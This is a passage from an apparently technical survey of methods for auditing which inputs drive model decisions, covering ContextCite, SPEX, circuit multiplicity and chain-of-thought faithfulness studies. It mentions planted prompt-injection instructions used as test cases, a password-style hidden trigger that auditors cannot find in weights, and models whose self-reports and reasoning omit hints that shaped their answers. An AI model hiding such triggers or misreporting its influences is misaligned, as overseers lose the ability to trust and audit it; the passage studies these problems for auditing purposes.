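With a prompt, the auditor already has the case of interest and wants to know which of its parts influenced the response. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, adapt LIME to this task. Their method, ContextCite, usually treats each sentence of the supplied text as one part and proceeds as follows:

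1. Keep or delete each sentence independently with probability one half.
2. Give the model the shortened text and compute the probability $p$ that it would produce the original response. This takes one evaluation, because the model computes a probability for every word of a given response.
3. Convert $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and so suits a linear rule better than a probability between 0 and 1.
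4. Repeat this for 32 to 256 random deletions.
5. Fit a Lasso that predicts the converted probability from the list of kept sentences. Each sentence's weight is its score.

In one example, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence text. ContextCite used 32 deletions to find two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one, so a linear rule fitted well.

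A count as low as 32 is plausible here because the auditor controls the deletions and can make the inputs independent. For independent inputs, the Lasso threshold from the section on linear rules gives about 21 examples when two of 98 inputs are relevant. This is a rough guide because the formula assumes normally distributed inputs and large problems. The same formula gives 57 when five of 166 sentences are relevant, so a response that draws on more sentences needs more deletions.

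Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and summarization, with average text lengths from 32 to 166 sentences. They measured how much the probability of the response fell when they removed the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite consistently matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning, as well as leave-one-out scores, which need one evaluation for every sentence.

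They also tested ContextCite on cases where they knew which sentence was responsible, because they had planted an instruction in the text that hijacked the response. ContextCite ranked that sentence first more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets contained only about 20 prompts each. In one failure, the planted instruction had changed the response only subtly.

The method is less reliable when several sentences contain the same information. Suppose three sentences state the same fact, and the model's score is 1 if at least one of them remains and 0 if none does. Each sentence matters only when random deletion has removed the other two, which happens a quarter of the time, so the best linear rule gives each sentence a weight of ¼. This rule predicts that deleting one sentence lowers the score by ¼, when the true effect is zero, and that deleting all three lowers it by ¾, when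 the true effect is 1. With five such sentences, each weight is 1/16, and the Lasso may drop all five.

An auditor can detect such problems by setting aside some random deletions and checking whether the fitted rule predicts their effects, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. In "Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," removing the first sentence may make "he" refer to someone else.

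### Recovering interactions

A linear rule also misses meanings that depend on a combination of words. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", scores for single words credit "never" and "fails" with a positive effect separately, although it comes from the double negative. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for such combinations without testing them all. They write the model's output as a sum of parities:

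$$f(m) = \sum_{k} F(k)\,(-1)^{m \cdot k}.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the model sees part $i$ and 0 if a placeholder replaces it, and $k$ marks the parts in an interaction. For example, an output that is 1 only when two words are both present is

$$m_1m_2 = \tfrac14\bigl(1 - (-1)^{m_1} - (-1)^{m_2} + (-1)^{m_1+m_2}\bigr).$$

With $n$ parts there are $2^n$ coefficients $F(k)$, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that each of these involves few parts. It finds the large coefficients in three steps.

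SPEX sorts the interactions into bins. It runs the model on all 256 combinations of eight random masks. A Fourier transform then turns the 256 outputs into 256 sums, each adding up the coefficients in one bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.

To identify the interaction in each bin, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with certain parts flipped from visible to hidden or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign exactly when an odd number of the flipped parts belong to its interaction. For an interaction between parts 2 and 5, flipping part 2 alone changes the sign, but flipping both parts does not. SPEX chooses which groups of parts to flip using an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications. The method still works if some of the signs are wrong. For 1,000 parts, it needs only 55 repetitions, whereas flipping each part in turn would take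 1,000.

SPEX sorts the interactions into bins in three different ways. Once it identifies an interaction in one sorting, it subtracts that interaction's coefficient from the other two, which may leave another interaction alone in its bin.

For about 1,000 parts, the total is $3 \times 256 \times 56 = 43{,}008$ evaluations. Kang and colleagues tested the fitted rule on new random masks and measured its accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the rule predicts. A value of 1 means the rule predicts the output perfectly, and a negative value means it does worse than always predicting the average. All methods in the comparison used the same number of evaluations.

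| Text | Evaluations | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews, 512–1,013 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| Wikipedia questions, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| Questions involving arithmetic, 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |

SHAP does badly here because its scores are designed to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict the output when random words are missing. SPEX is better than LIME throughout, but in the last row it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. In one example of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

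Evaluating a large model tens of thousands of times takes too much compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore use another regularity in how parts of the input interact. Important interactions tend to come with important smaller ones, so if parts 1, 2 and 3 interact strongly, the pairs among them usually do too. When they removed one part at a time from each of the strongest interactions, the smaller interaction that remained was also among the strongest in more than 80% of cases. This figure comes from 20 examples in each of two tasks, and only from SPEX fits with an $R^2$ above 0.9.

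ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits boosted decision trees to the outputs, and converts the trees into coefficients $F(k)$. Trees suit this structure because they add one part at a time, so they tend to build larger interactions out of smaller ones. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees.

For an input with $n$ parts, Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ evaluations, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 parts. SPEX needs about 20,000 for 100 parts. Across four datasets with 60 to 512 parts, ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more accurate than a Lasso on single parts. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many evaluations as SPEX to reach the same accuracy.

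Both methods depend on their assumptions about the model. SPEX can easily recover a parity of five parts because it has only one nonzero coefficient apart from the constant, but the parity has no smaller interactions for the trees in ProxySPEX to build on. Both methods fail on the network with the 20-bit pattern. Its output is a product of 21 conditions, which spreads over $2^{21}$ coefficients, each of size $1/2^{21}$. $R^2$ could be high despite the failure, because random masks almost never match the pattern.

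$R^2$ also weights all masks equally, and most masks remove about half of the text. An auditor may instead want to know what happens when only one part is missing from the full prompt.

### Leave-one-out effects in long prompts

The direct way to measure every leave-one-out effect in a prompt of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) is to delete each token in turn, which takes $n$ evaluations. In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, showed that under a certain condition, about

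$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

evaluations are enough to estimate all of them to an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is. The formula leaves out a constant factor. Each evaluation must also return derivatives, so the method requires access to the weights or a provider who computes the derivatives.

To use derivatives, the researchers make deletion gradual. A number $w_i$ between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the model's attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens, suppresses token $i$. At $w_i = 0$ the token is fully present. At $w_i = 1$ the result is the same as deleting it while the other tokens keep their positions. Let $\phi(w)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the original response. With all other tokens present, fully deleting token $i$ gives

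$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + T^{(1)}_{i} + T^{(2)}_{ii} + T^{(3)}_{iii} + \dots,$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and the terms $T^{(r)}$ are the coefficients of the Taylor series of $\phi$ around the full prompt.

One evaluation with derivatives provides $\phi(0)$ and $T^{(1)}_i$ for every token exactly. The next term is harder, because $T^{(2)}$ is a table of $n^2$ numbers and the auditor needs its diagonal. A random direction $g$ avoids computing the whole table. If the entries of $g$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

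$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[g_i \sum_j T^{(2)}_{ij} g_j\Bigr] = T^{(2)}_{ii},$$

because the products $g_ig_j$ with $j \neq i$ average to zero. One evaluation returns the sum over $j$ for all $n$ tokens at once. Higher terms work similarly with complex random numbers, and the same evaluation provides them too.

Such estimates are noisy, and reducing the error of an ordinary average to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Liaw and colleagues do better by treating the noisiest tokens separately. The noise for token $i$ depends on the size of the entries in its row of the table. If the squares of all the entries add up to a bounded total, only about $1/\varepsilon$ tokens can have a noise variance above $\varepsilon$. The algorithm deletes those tokens one by one and measures the effects exactly. For all other tokens, the error after $m$ samples is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, so it falls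 to $\varepsilon$ when $m$ is about $1/\varepsilon$. (The square root of the logarithm in the result comes from a more careful version of this argument.)

The condition that keeps this total bounded is *stability*, which Sam Gunn introduced earlier in 2026 for measuring the influence of training examples. It requires that for every $B > 0$ and every order $r \geq 1$,

$$\sqrt{\text{sum of the squared entries of } T^{(r)}} \;\leq\; \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r},$$

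where $\alpha(B)$ should not grow with the length of the prompt. The theorem uses this only for $B = 4$, and its guaranteed error is $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$. Stability limits both the number of tokens that can matter and the strength of their interactions. If every pair of tokens interacted with the same strength $c$, for instance, the left side for $r = 2$ would be about $cn$. The model would then be stable only if $c$ shrank in proportion to $1/n$ as the prompt grew.

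Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method using the same kind of evaluation can do substantially better. They consider functions of the form $\phi(w) = w^\top A w$, for which the leave-one-out effects are the diagonal entries of the matrix $A$. Each evaluation then reveals only the products of $A$ with two vectors. If $A$ is random and a method obtains too few products, at least half of the diagonal entries remain partly unknown, so at least one estimate is likely to be far off. The lower bound does not cover methods that examine the weights in other ways.

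The number of evaluations does not depend on $n$, but this helps only for very long prompts. With the constants in the proof, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a 1% risk of failure require about 114,000 evaluations, so for shorter prompts, deleting every token in turn takes less computation. The constants are probably larger than necessary, but each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary one.

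In a much smaller experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, 12 short documents and asked what color a certain coating turns when heated. Only the seventh document contained the answer. They directly measured the effect of deleting that document, then kept it in the prompt and estimated the effects of the other 11 using eight random directions. In 128 repetitions, the estimates varied less than those of an earlier method with the same number of directions. The overall size of the Taylor coefficients fell with each order up to the fourth, which is consistent with stability.

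They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that with 12 documents, direct deletion may be faster. They also set aside the document with by far the largest effect before checking the coefficients. It is still unknown whether stability holds for a large model and a prompt of 100,000 tokens, where the method would be useful.

### Checking explanations from an untrusted provider

Sometimes the auditor can't choose queries and has only the decisions and explanations that a provider hands out. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how many of these the auditor must collect to check whether the explanations fit the model. In their setup, each explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule for that region. For example, a bank might state that it refuses all applicants with income below one level and debts above another.

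An explanation's *local loss* is the share of cases in its region where the simple rule gives the wrong decision. The auditor receives $n$ random cases with their decisions and explanations, and wants to estimate how often the local loss exceeds a chosen threshold.

To check one explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. The number of random cases required therefore depends on *locality*, written $\lambda$, which is the probability that a random case falls in the smallest region. Among $n$ random cases, about $n\lambda$ fall in that region. If $\lambda$ is one in a million, a million cases provide only about one to compare with the explanation.

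In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing by combining weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this by constructing classifiers for which a handful of cases per region carry no information about whether the explanations are accurate. They prove that the number of cases must grow almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. A simple procedure that checks the explanations of half the cases against the decisions in the other half succeeds with a number proportional to $1/\lambda$, apart from logarithmic factors.

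The region where an explanation applies can be extremely small when there are many inputs. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the classifier separates the middle sphere from the other two. Any linear explanation of a case on the outer sphere that applies within a ball around that case is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 20 inputs, that limit is less than one case in a billion. For tables with few inputs, the regions can be large enough to check. This framework doesn't cover Shapley values because they don't come with a region or a local rule.

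An auditor who could draw realistic cases from inside a region and submit them to the model would need only about 740 to estimate one explanation's local loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region. This is one reason to give auditors more access than customers have, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend.

They stress that passing the check isn't enough to establish trust. In the earlier example of the two squares, where a rule on either input fits all the data, a provider whose network uses only $x_1$ could explain its outputs in terms of $x_2$ and still have a local loss of exactly zero. A query where the two rules disagree would expose the false explanation, but checking more cases would not.

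### Reading the weights

An auditor with the weights knows the function completely, so every question about the relevant set has a definite answer. Computing it can still be infeasible. To see why, take any logical formula with yes-or-no variables, and add one more input, $z$:

$$f(x, z) = \bigl(\text{the formula is true for } x\bigr) \text{ AND } z.$$

If some $x$ makes the formula true, changing $z$ changes the output for that $x$. If no $x$ does, the output is always 0. So $f$ depends on $z$ exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

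A small ReLU network can compute $f$, because each logical operation on zeros and ones needs at most one unit:

$$\text{NOT } a = 1 - a, \qquad a \text{ AND } b = \max(0,\, a + b - 1), \qquad a \text{ OR } b = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - a - b).$$

For example, the formula

$$(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_1 \text{ OR NOT } x_2) \text{ AND } (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ OR NOT } x_2)$$

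is never true, since each of its four parts excludes one combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The corresponding network has nonzero weights leading from all three inputs to the output, yet it depends on none of them. Here an auditor can check all four combinations. With 300 variables there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, so a fast method for deciding dependence anywhere in every network would solve every problem in NP quickly. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Deciding dependence anywhere is therefore *NP-hard*. Two evaluations can prove that $z$ is relevant, but no similarly short proof of irrelevance is known for networks in general.

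Finding a small $\delta$-sufficient set appears to be harder still. A set of inputs is $\delta$-sufficient for a single decision if fixing them preserves that decision with probability at least $\delta$ when the other inputs are random. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) prove that, for networks whose inputs are independent fair bits, deciding whether a $\delta$-sufficient set of at most $k$ inputs exists is NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete for any $\delta$ with $½ \le \delta < 1$.

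The NP part of the name comes from the number of sets to consider, which is about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ for 10 inputs out of 100. The PP part comes from the difficulty of checking a single set. PP is a class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of all possible outcomes have some property. With 10 of 100 bits fixed, the other 90 have about $10^{27}$ combinations.

Random sampling largely removes the second difficulty. It can't distinguish a probability just above $\delta$ from one just below, but an auditor rarely needs that much precision. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also consider an easier version that only requires distinguishing sets that preserve the decision with probability at least $\delta$ from sets that do so with probability at most $\delta - \gamma$, for some gap $\gamma$.

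The first difficulty remains even then, and accepting a set somewhat larger than the smallest doesn't remove it. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest possible size, for any $\alpha > 0$. With 1,000 inputs and $\alpha = 0.1$, this factor is about 500. Listing all the inputs achieves a factor of $d$, so in the worst case a fast algorithm can guarantee little improvement over that.

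The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect these results, because they assume only the weaker claim that P differs from NP. The new algorithms for 3SAT do not run in polynomial time, and whether P equals NP is still open. If the two classes differ, as most researchers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve any of these problems for all networks.

The theorems concern the hardest networks of each size, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. Zero first-layer weights can rule an input out immediately. The weights may also reveal the 20-bit pattern that takes about a million queries to find, because the signs of a unit's incoming weights show the pattern if the unit fires only for that pattern. But a developer who wants to hide a dependence can choose a harder condition. The network could contain a scrambled version of a password and use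 $z$ only when the user's text, scrambled in the same way, matches it. An auditor who reads the weights might notice this check, but could not find the text that passes it if the scrambling is hard to reverse.

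## Auditing which parts of a prompt decided an answer

Nobody knows which parts of a long prompt a language model used to produce its answer, so an audit method can be wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers therefore test these methods on models whose relevant inputs they already know. In 2023 the AttributionLab project did this by setting the weights of small networks by hand. In newer tests, researchers train a language model to follow a rule they chose.

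### Planted rules in language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions about car purchases, film choices or safety policy violations. Each prompt describes a case with ten named fields. Each model follows its own decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields.

The models also differ in how they explain themselves. A third of them learned to add the true reason to each decision. Another third learned to give reasons from a false rule that has no field in common with the true one, and the rest learned no explanations. Zhong and colleagues varied this because an internal tool can look useful when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. Let $D$ be the recorded decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of the tool, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's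 decision on it. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about $Y$ to what the auditor already has. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

The auditor in these tests was a language model, GPT-5.1. It received ten random cases with the audited model's decisions, plus the output of one tool for the same cases, and wrote a rule. A second language model applied that rule to 90 other cases, and the table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

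| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
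| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a variant of the gradient with different rules for passing credit back through the layers. The logit lens translates the activations of each layer into words, and circuit tracing maps how internal features influence one another. Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true. When they were absent or false, the two gradient-based scores raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The other internal tools gave no reliable gain. (The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points in either direction.)

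To find out why, Zhong and colleagues measured what the tools' scores depended on, using five two-valued fields in the car models. For relevance patching, which field was scored explained 3% of the variation in the scores, and whether the rule used that field explained another 56%. For the logit lens, the figures were 47% and 2%. They conclude that gradients reflect what the model does with a field, while most other tools mainly reflect how the model represents the task. The logit lens, for instance, gives some fields high scores whether or not the rule uses them.

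The gradient-based scores helped more with naming the right fields than with predicting decisions. For trees with four fields and no explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score, which combines the share of true fields found with the share of named fields that are true, from 34% to 57%. Accuracy in predicting decisions rose only from 57% to 61%. Such a tree has 16 end points, and ten cases can reach at most ten of them. Because at least six of the tree's decisions never appear in the evidence, an auditor who knows which fields are relevant may still be unable to predict the model's decisions.

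Knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as seeing inside the model. One program in the comparison used only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree. It took a majority vote among trees that fitted the decisions and was right in 76% to 79% of cases, about as often as the auditor with gradients. As in the section on identifiability, considering fewer candidate rules can take the place of more evidence.

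Refining tools of this kind may not improve their accuracy much. Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent try 78 variants of the audit procedure over about 25 hours, and the best was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching.

The audited models are small, and their prompts name every field. The auditor also could not choose the ten cases. If it could, the binary search from the previous section could start from any two cases with different decisions and find a relevant field within four queries.

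### An auditor that chooses its own queries

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) gave an auditor this freedom. The audited models were conventional ones that predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 measurements, so the audit tested table fields rather than prompts. Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated risk for a subgroup of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary value. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could see only the predictions for inputs it chose, and it audited each of the 32 models three times.

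GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). All three failures were on the same model, whose reversed risk factor had the smallest effect. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, the evidence consists of 24 results, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, so the experiment does not show whether it would notice an unexpected one.

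The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a predefined test that required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Most of these described a real effect that was smaller or held only for some patients. For 15% of the checkable reports, the program could not find the problem in the model. The auditor listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful audits. But a problem listed first was not necessarily a serious fault, because the auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of unflawed models, and in 11 of those the first problem listed was not in the model.

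These results suggest using a language model to propose dependences and a program to test each one. Testing a proposal takes much less work than searching for one, since the auditor already knows which input to change. The detection rate was probably high partly because the flaws appeared often. The planted subgroups contained 6% to 13% of patients, so ordinary queries would often reach them. A flaw that appeared only for one pattern of 20 bits would take about a million queries to find, as the previous section explained.

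Access to the weights made little difference. In each audit, GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula that imitated the model. For two neural networks that it audited both ways, the formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in the output with the weights and 94.7% without them.

### Many circuits for one behavior

An auditor who has the weights may want to explain how the network reaches its output. A common approach is to look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that reproduces the behavior. There may be more than one such explanation.

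In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its output perfectly. Each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates matching their activations in 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

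All 45,543 explanations have the same relevant set because that set depends only on the function. The evidence can therefore determine which inputs matter while leaving thousands of possible explanations of the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues worked with toy networks and do not claim that large models behave the same way.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) suggests that the problem also occurs in a real language model, though a small one. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on a standard task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. He tried 15,840 combinations of settings that published tools offer, and converted each resulting circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. About half of the combinations produced a statement. Two statements picked at random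 disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. With size held fixed and left out of the statement, two statements still disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information, but not enough for two auditors to expect the same conclusion. Mahale also tested statements meant for a person affected by a decision, which focus on the part of the input that mattered. In the coarsest version, which allowed only two answers, two statements still disagreed 39.5% of the time.

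Mahale proposes that an auditor who tolerates a share $\alpha$ of dissent should file a statement only if at least $1 - \alpha$ of the defensible settings lead to it. The most common statement about GPT-2 came from 41% of the settings, far below the 80% required even with a tolerance of 20%. The rule can apply to any audit method. For example, an auditor can test whether part of a prompt mattered without using a circuit, by changing that part in several reasonable ways and checking that they all lead to the same conclusion.

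### Asking the model what it relied on

Users usually see one answer and cannot run such tests, so it would help them if the model correctly named the information its answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested whether eleven frontier models could do this in October 2026. They asked 1,708 trivia and misconception questions, each once with the user suggesting the right answer and once with the user suggesting a wrong one. They prompted the model to end with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge.

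To find out whether a suggestion had really mattered, the researchers removed it and asked the question four more times. Let $c$ be the number of these four answers that match the suggestion. They classified a suggestion as

$$\begin{cases} \text{influential} & \text{if the original answer matches it and } c \leq 1, \\ \text{not influential} & \text{if the original answer does not match it or } c \geq 3, \end{cases}$$

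and left out the remaining cases, where the original answer matches and $c = 2$.

A model can err by omitting a suggestion that influenced its answer or by naming one that did not. Balanced accuracy weights these errors equally by averaging the share of influential suggestions that the model names and the share of other suggestions that it does not name. A model that always or never names the suggestion scores 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

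| Model | Named the suggestion when influential | Named it when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most models' statements about what influenced their answers left out influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini's statements included most of the influential suggestions, but they included the non-influential ones almost as often, so they were of little use for telling the two apart.

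Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models to report these influences more accurately. They trained each model on its own responses, changing only the final line so that it named the suggestion or other source when the removal test showed an influence and read "none" otherwise. On a test set of user suggestions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 before training to 0.85–0.90 after.

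Part of this gain would be possible without any knowledge of what influenced the model. A model rarely gives a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it, so a rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89. But this rule cannot distinguish answers that depend on the suggestion from answers that merely agree with it. Among answers that agreed, it scores exactly 0.50 by construction, while the three models that Zhou and colleagues analyzed most closely scored 0.69 to 0.82 after training. These models therefore learned something about dependence, but it may not be introspection, because a simple classifier could partly predict influence from the question and the suggested answer alone.

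What the models learned also depended on which sources the training covered. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of search results, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four types of source helped with some new types, but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation).

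Four repetitions are enough for averages over many questions, but not for a firm conclusion about one answer. Suppose the model would give the suggested answer half of the time without the suggestion. The probability that it gives that answer at most once in four repetitions is $5/16$ (31%), and in that case an answer matching the suggestion would count as influenced. Even if none of the four answers matches, the true rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 repetitions without a match.

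### Dependence and internal reliance

The removal test measures what Zhou and colleagues call "dependence, not internal reliance". Suppose a document in the prompt says "Paris", and the model would have answered "Paris" without it. The model's internal computation may still draw heavily on the document, but removing it doesn't change the answer, so the test classifies it as not influential. The test also doesn't count a source as influential if it changes the answer to something other than what the source claims, for instance by prompting the model to correct the claim.

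Two sources with the same content cause a more serious problem. Suppose two documents state a fact that the model did not learn in training. Removing either document alone doesn't change the answer, as with the two loan fields under the earlier OR rule, so by the definition above neither was influential. A perfectly accurate report under this definition would be "none", and the user would conclude that the answer came from the model's training. Zhou and colleagues tested only single sources and sources that contradict one another, but this problem follows directly from their definition.

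The remedy is to remove sources in groups. With four repetitions per test, removing ten sources one at a time takes 40 additional answers, and removing every combination would take 4,092. An auditor can usually avoid most of this work by first looking for sources that support the same answer and removing those together. When it is less obvious which sources are related, deleting sources at random, as ContextCite does, can suggest which groups to test.

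### Three claims about written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a prompt contains a hint that the answer is X, and the model answers X. An auditor might claim that the hint changed the answer, that the reasoning mentions the hint, or that the hint affected the answer through the reasoning. None of these claims implies another. Removing the hint and rerunning the model can establish the first, and reading the reasoning can establish the second, but the third requires a different experiment.

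Whether an auditor finds that a model acknowledged a hint depends partly on whether they check its reasoning or its final answer. In Young's study of 12 reasoning models, a keyword search found acknowledgments of influential hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Training can widen this gap. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge in its reasoning when a suggestion was shaping its answer. After training, the balanced accuracy of these acknowledgments was 0.74 in the reasoning but exactly 0.50, which is chance level, in the final answer that a user reads.

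To test the third claim, an auditor can vary the prompt and the reasoning separately. The auditor collects two reasoning texts from the model, one written with the hint in the prompt and one written without it. The auditor then pairs each text with each version of the prompt and has the model complete only the answer. The probabilities of answering X below are invented to show three possible patterns.

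| Hint in the prompt | Reasoning written with the hint | Reasoning carries the effect | Effect bypasses the reasoning | Either path is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first and last rows are the same in all three patterns, so a removal test cannot tell them apart, and the reasoning could mention the hint in any of them. In the last pattern, changing only the prompt or only the reasoning has no effect, because the two paths are redundant in the same way as two duplicate documents. Only the full set of four combinations reveals this. (Two of the combinations would not occur in normal use, so the model's behavior on them may be unusual.)

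Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ran a similar test on a small model trained on arithmetic with reinforcement learning. Each problem came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. They changed the guess either in the prompt or where it appeared in the reasoning, and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted. As ordinary training went on, changing the guess in the prompt came to have more effect than changing it in the reasoning, so the guess was increasingly influencing the answer without going through the written steps. With three of four modified training methods, changing the guess in the reasoning had about as much effect as changing it in the prompt, or more.

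Jia and colleagues also propose general measures that do not require a hint. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the written reasoning and $A$ the answer. They ask three things of faithful reasoning:

- It is *sufficient*: the uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ about the answer is low once we know the reasoning.
- It is *complete*: the prompt adds almost no information about the answer to what the reasoning contains, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
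- It is *necessary*: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

One way to measure necessity is to block the model's access to its reasoning while it writes the answer, and record how much the answer probabilities change. Jia and colleagues tested this measure on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. The first model acknowledged the hint in 89% of these cases and the second in 54%, but the measure ranked the second model's reasoning as more necessary. Gradient-based measures ranked the two models in the expected order.

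Jia and colleagues treat this as a fault in the blocking measure, but the two rankings need not agree, because acknowledging a hint is the second of the three claims and necessity concerns the third. There are also only two models, so even a worthless measure would have an even chance of ranking them as expected.

Another of their experiments shows that the first two claims are distinct. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with ordinary training and one with modified training, on mathematics problems without hints, then tested both with wrong hints. The two versions followed the hints about equally often. When the modified version followed a hint, its reasoning contained the hint about 90% of the time, while the ordinary version's reasoning revealed it less and less as training went on. The modified training therefore made the hints' influence easier to see but did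 not reduce it.

### Which reasoning steps matter

Even when reasoning does affect the answer, reading it may not show which steps were important. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by letting the model continue many times from just before it and from just after it. If $h$ is the text so far, the importance of a step $a$ is

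$$\Pr(\text{final answer} \mid h, a) - \Pr(\text{final answer} \mid h),$$

where the final answer is the one the model originally gave. The researchers estimated each probability from 50 continuations. They called a step consequential if it clearly changed the probability by more than 0.1.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first remark did not change the probability of the final answer, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

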